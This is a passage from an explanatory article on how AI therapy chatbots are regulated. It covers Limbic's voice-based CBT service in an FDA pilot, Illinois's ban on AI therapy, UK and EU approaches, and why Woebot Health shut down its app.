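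The comparison is helpful but has two weak points. Unlike a bad therapist, who harms only their own clients, a bad update reaches every user at once. Researchers also don't yet know which exam would predict recovery. LLMs with Limbic's layer scored higher than human therapists on a test of CBT skill, but no trial has shown that the layer helps users recover.

MedTech Dive reports two further ideas from the paper. Companies that make underlying models could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about them, to use when it reviews devices built on those models. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would bring useful products to patients sooner, but the FDA would have to rely more on data collected without a control group.

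The FDA has not yet published its guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, the guidance most relevant to therapy chatbots. It is listed in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* and was still "under construction" in September.

### A pilot before authorization

Limbic's new generative therapy service, Unpacked, has entered TEMPO, an FDA pilot program that lets companies offer certain devices and collect data without prior authorization. Unpacked provides CBT in 20-minute phone calls with an AI voice. It is for people with significant depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the US government's insurance program mainly for older people. Clinicians review the sessions, get safety alerts in real time and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The FDA limits the pilot to devices that patients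 use alongside clinician-supervised treatment and that pose no potential for serious risk.

Limbic's application included nine peer-reviewed studies. But the trial in which its app did no better than a workbook tested text conversations with adults who were recruited online and weren't in therapy. Unpacked uses calls, has different patients and puts a clinician in charge, so that result is weak evidence for or against it. The pilot will show how patients fare and what goes wrong, but unless someone adds a comparison group, it won't show whether the calls caused any improvement.

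### Rules outside the FDA

Some US states have acted without waiting for the FDA. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals and bars them from handing therapeutic conversations over to AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that other states are introducing measures to curb autonomous AI therapy. A ban like the one in Illinois doesn't depend on what any version of a chatbot can do, so it still applies after the model changes, and even an excellent trial wouldn't make a chatbot legal there as a therapist.

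In the United Kingdom, Limbic was the first company to have a mental health AI product certified as a Class IIa medical device, a medium-risk category. Certification covers a particular product and its intended use, so it provides little evidence about a company's other chatbots. According to Miguel Amador of the consultancy Complear Health, shared testing facilities and networks for pooling patient data are emerging in the European Union. He urged the FDA's advisers to support something similar. Regulators could use such facilities and networks to compare successive versions of a chatbot without relying only on its maker.

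### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health retired its app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). She also said AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025).

The app had been available without a prescription since 2017, so the FDA's requirements better explain why the business failed than why the app had to close. Woebot Health was also developing a treatment for postpartum depression, which the FDA gave "breakthrough" status in 2021, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). That status can speed up a review, but it isn't an authorization. Bradley Karlin, of the US government's health research agency ARPA-H, told the FDA's advisers that insurers tend to pay for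 authorized prescription products and don't yet cover conversational tools that work alone. Without authorization, Woebot Health may have had few customers willing to pay.

Darcy's account is plausible, but it omits Woebot's own trial results, which would have made authorization difficult even if LLMs had never appeared. The 2017 trial was small, and the later trial with new mothers, which the company ended early, couldn't show a benefit for depression.

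Woebot's closure is discouraging for anyone who wants chatbots to match the versions tested in trials. Woebot used prewritten replies and had more randomized trials than almost any competitor. Meanwhile, companies can sell generative chatbots for "wellness" without FDA review, as long as they don't claim to treat an illness, and can change them at any time. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that many are staying in unregulated areas like this until the FDA clarifies what evidence it will require.
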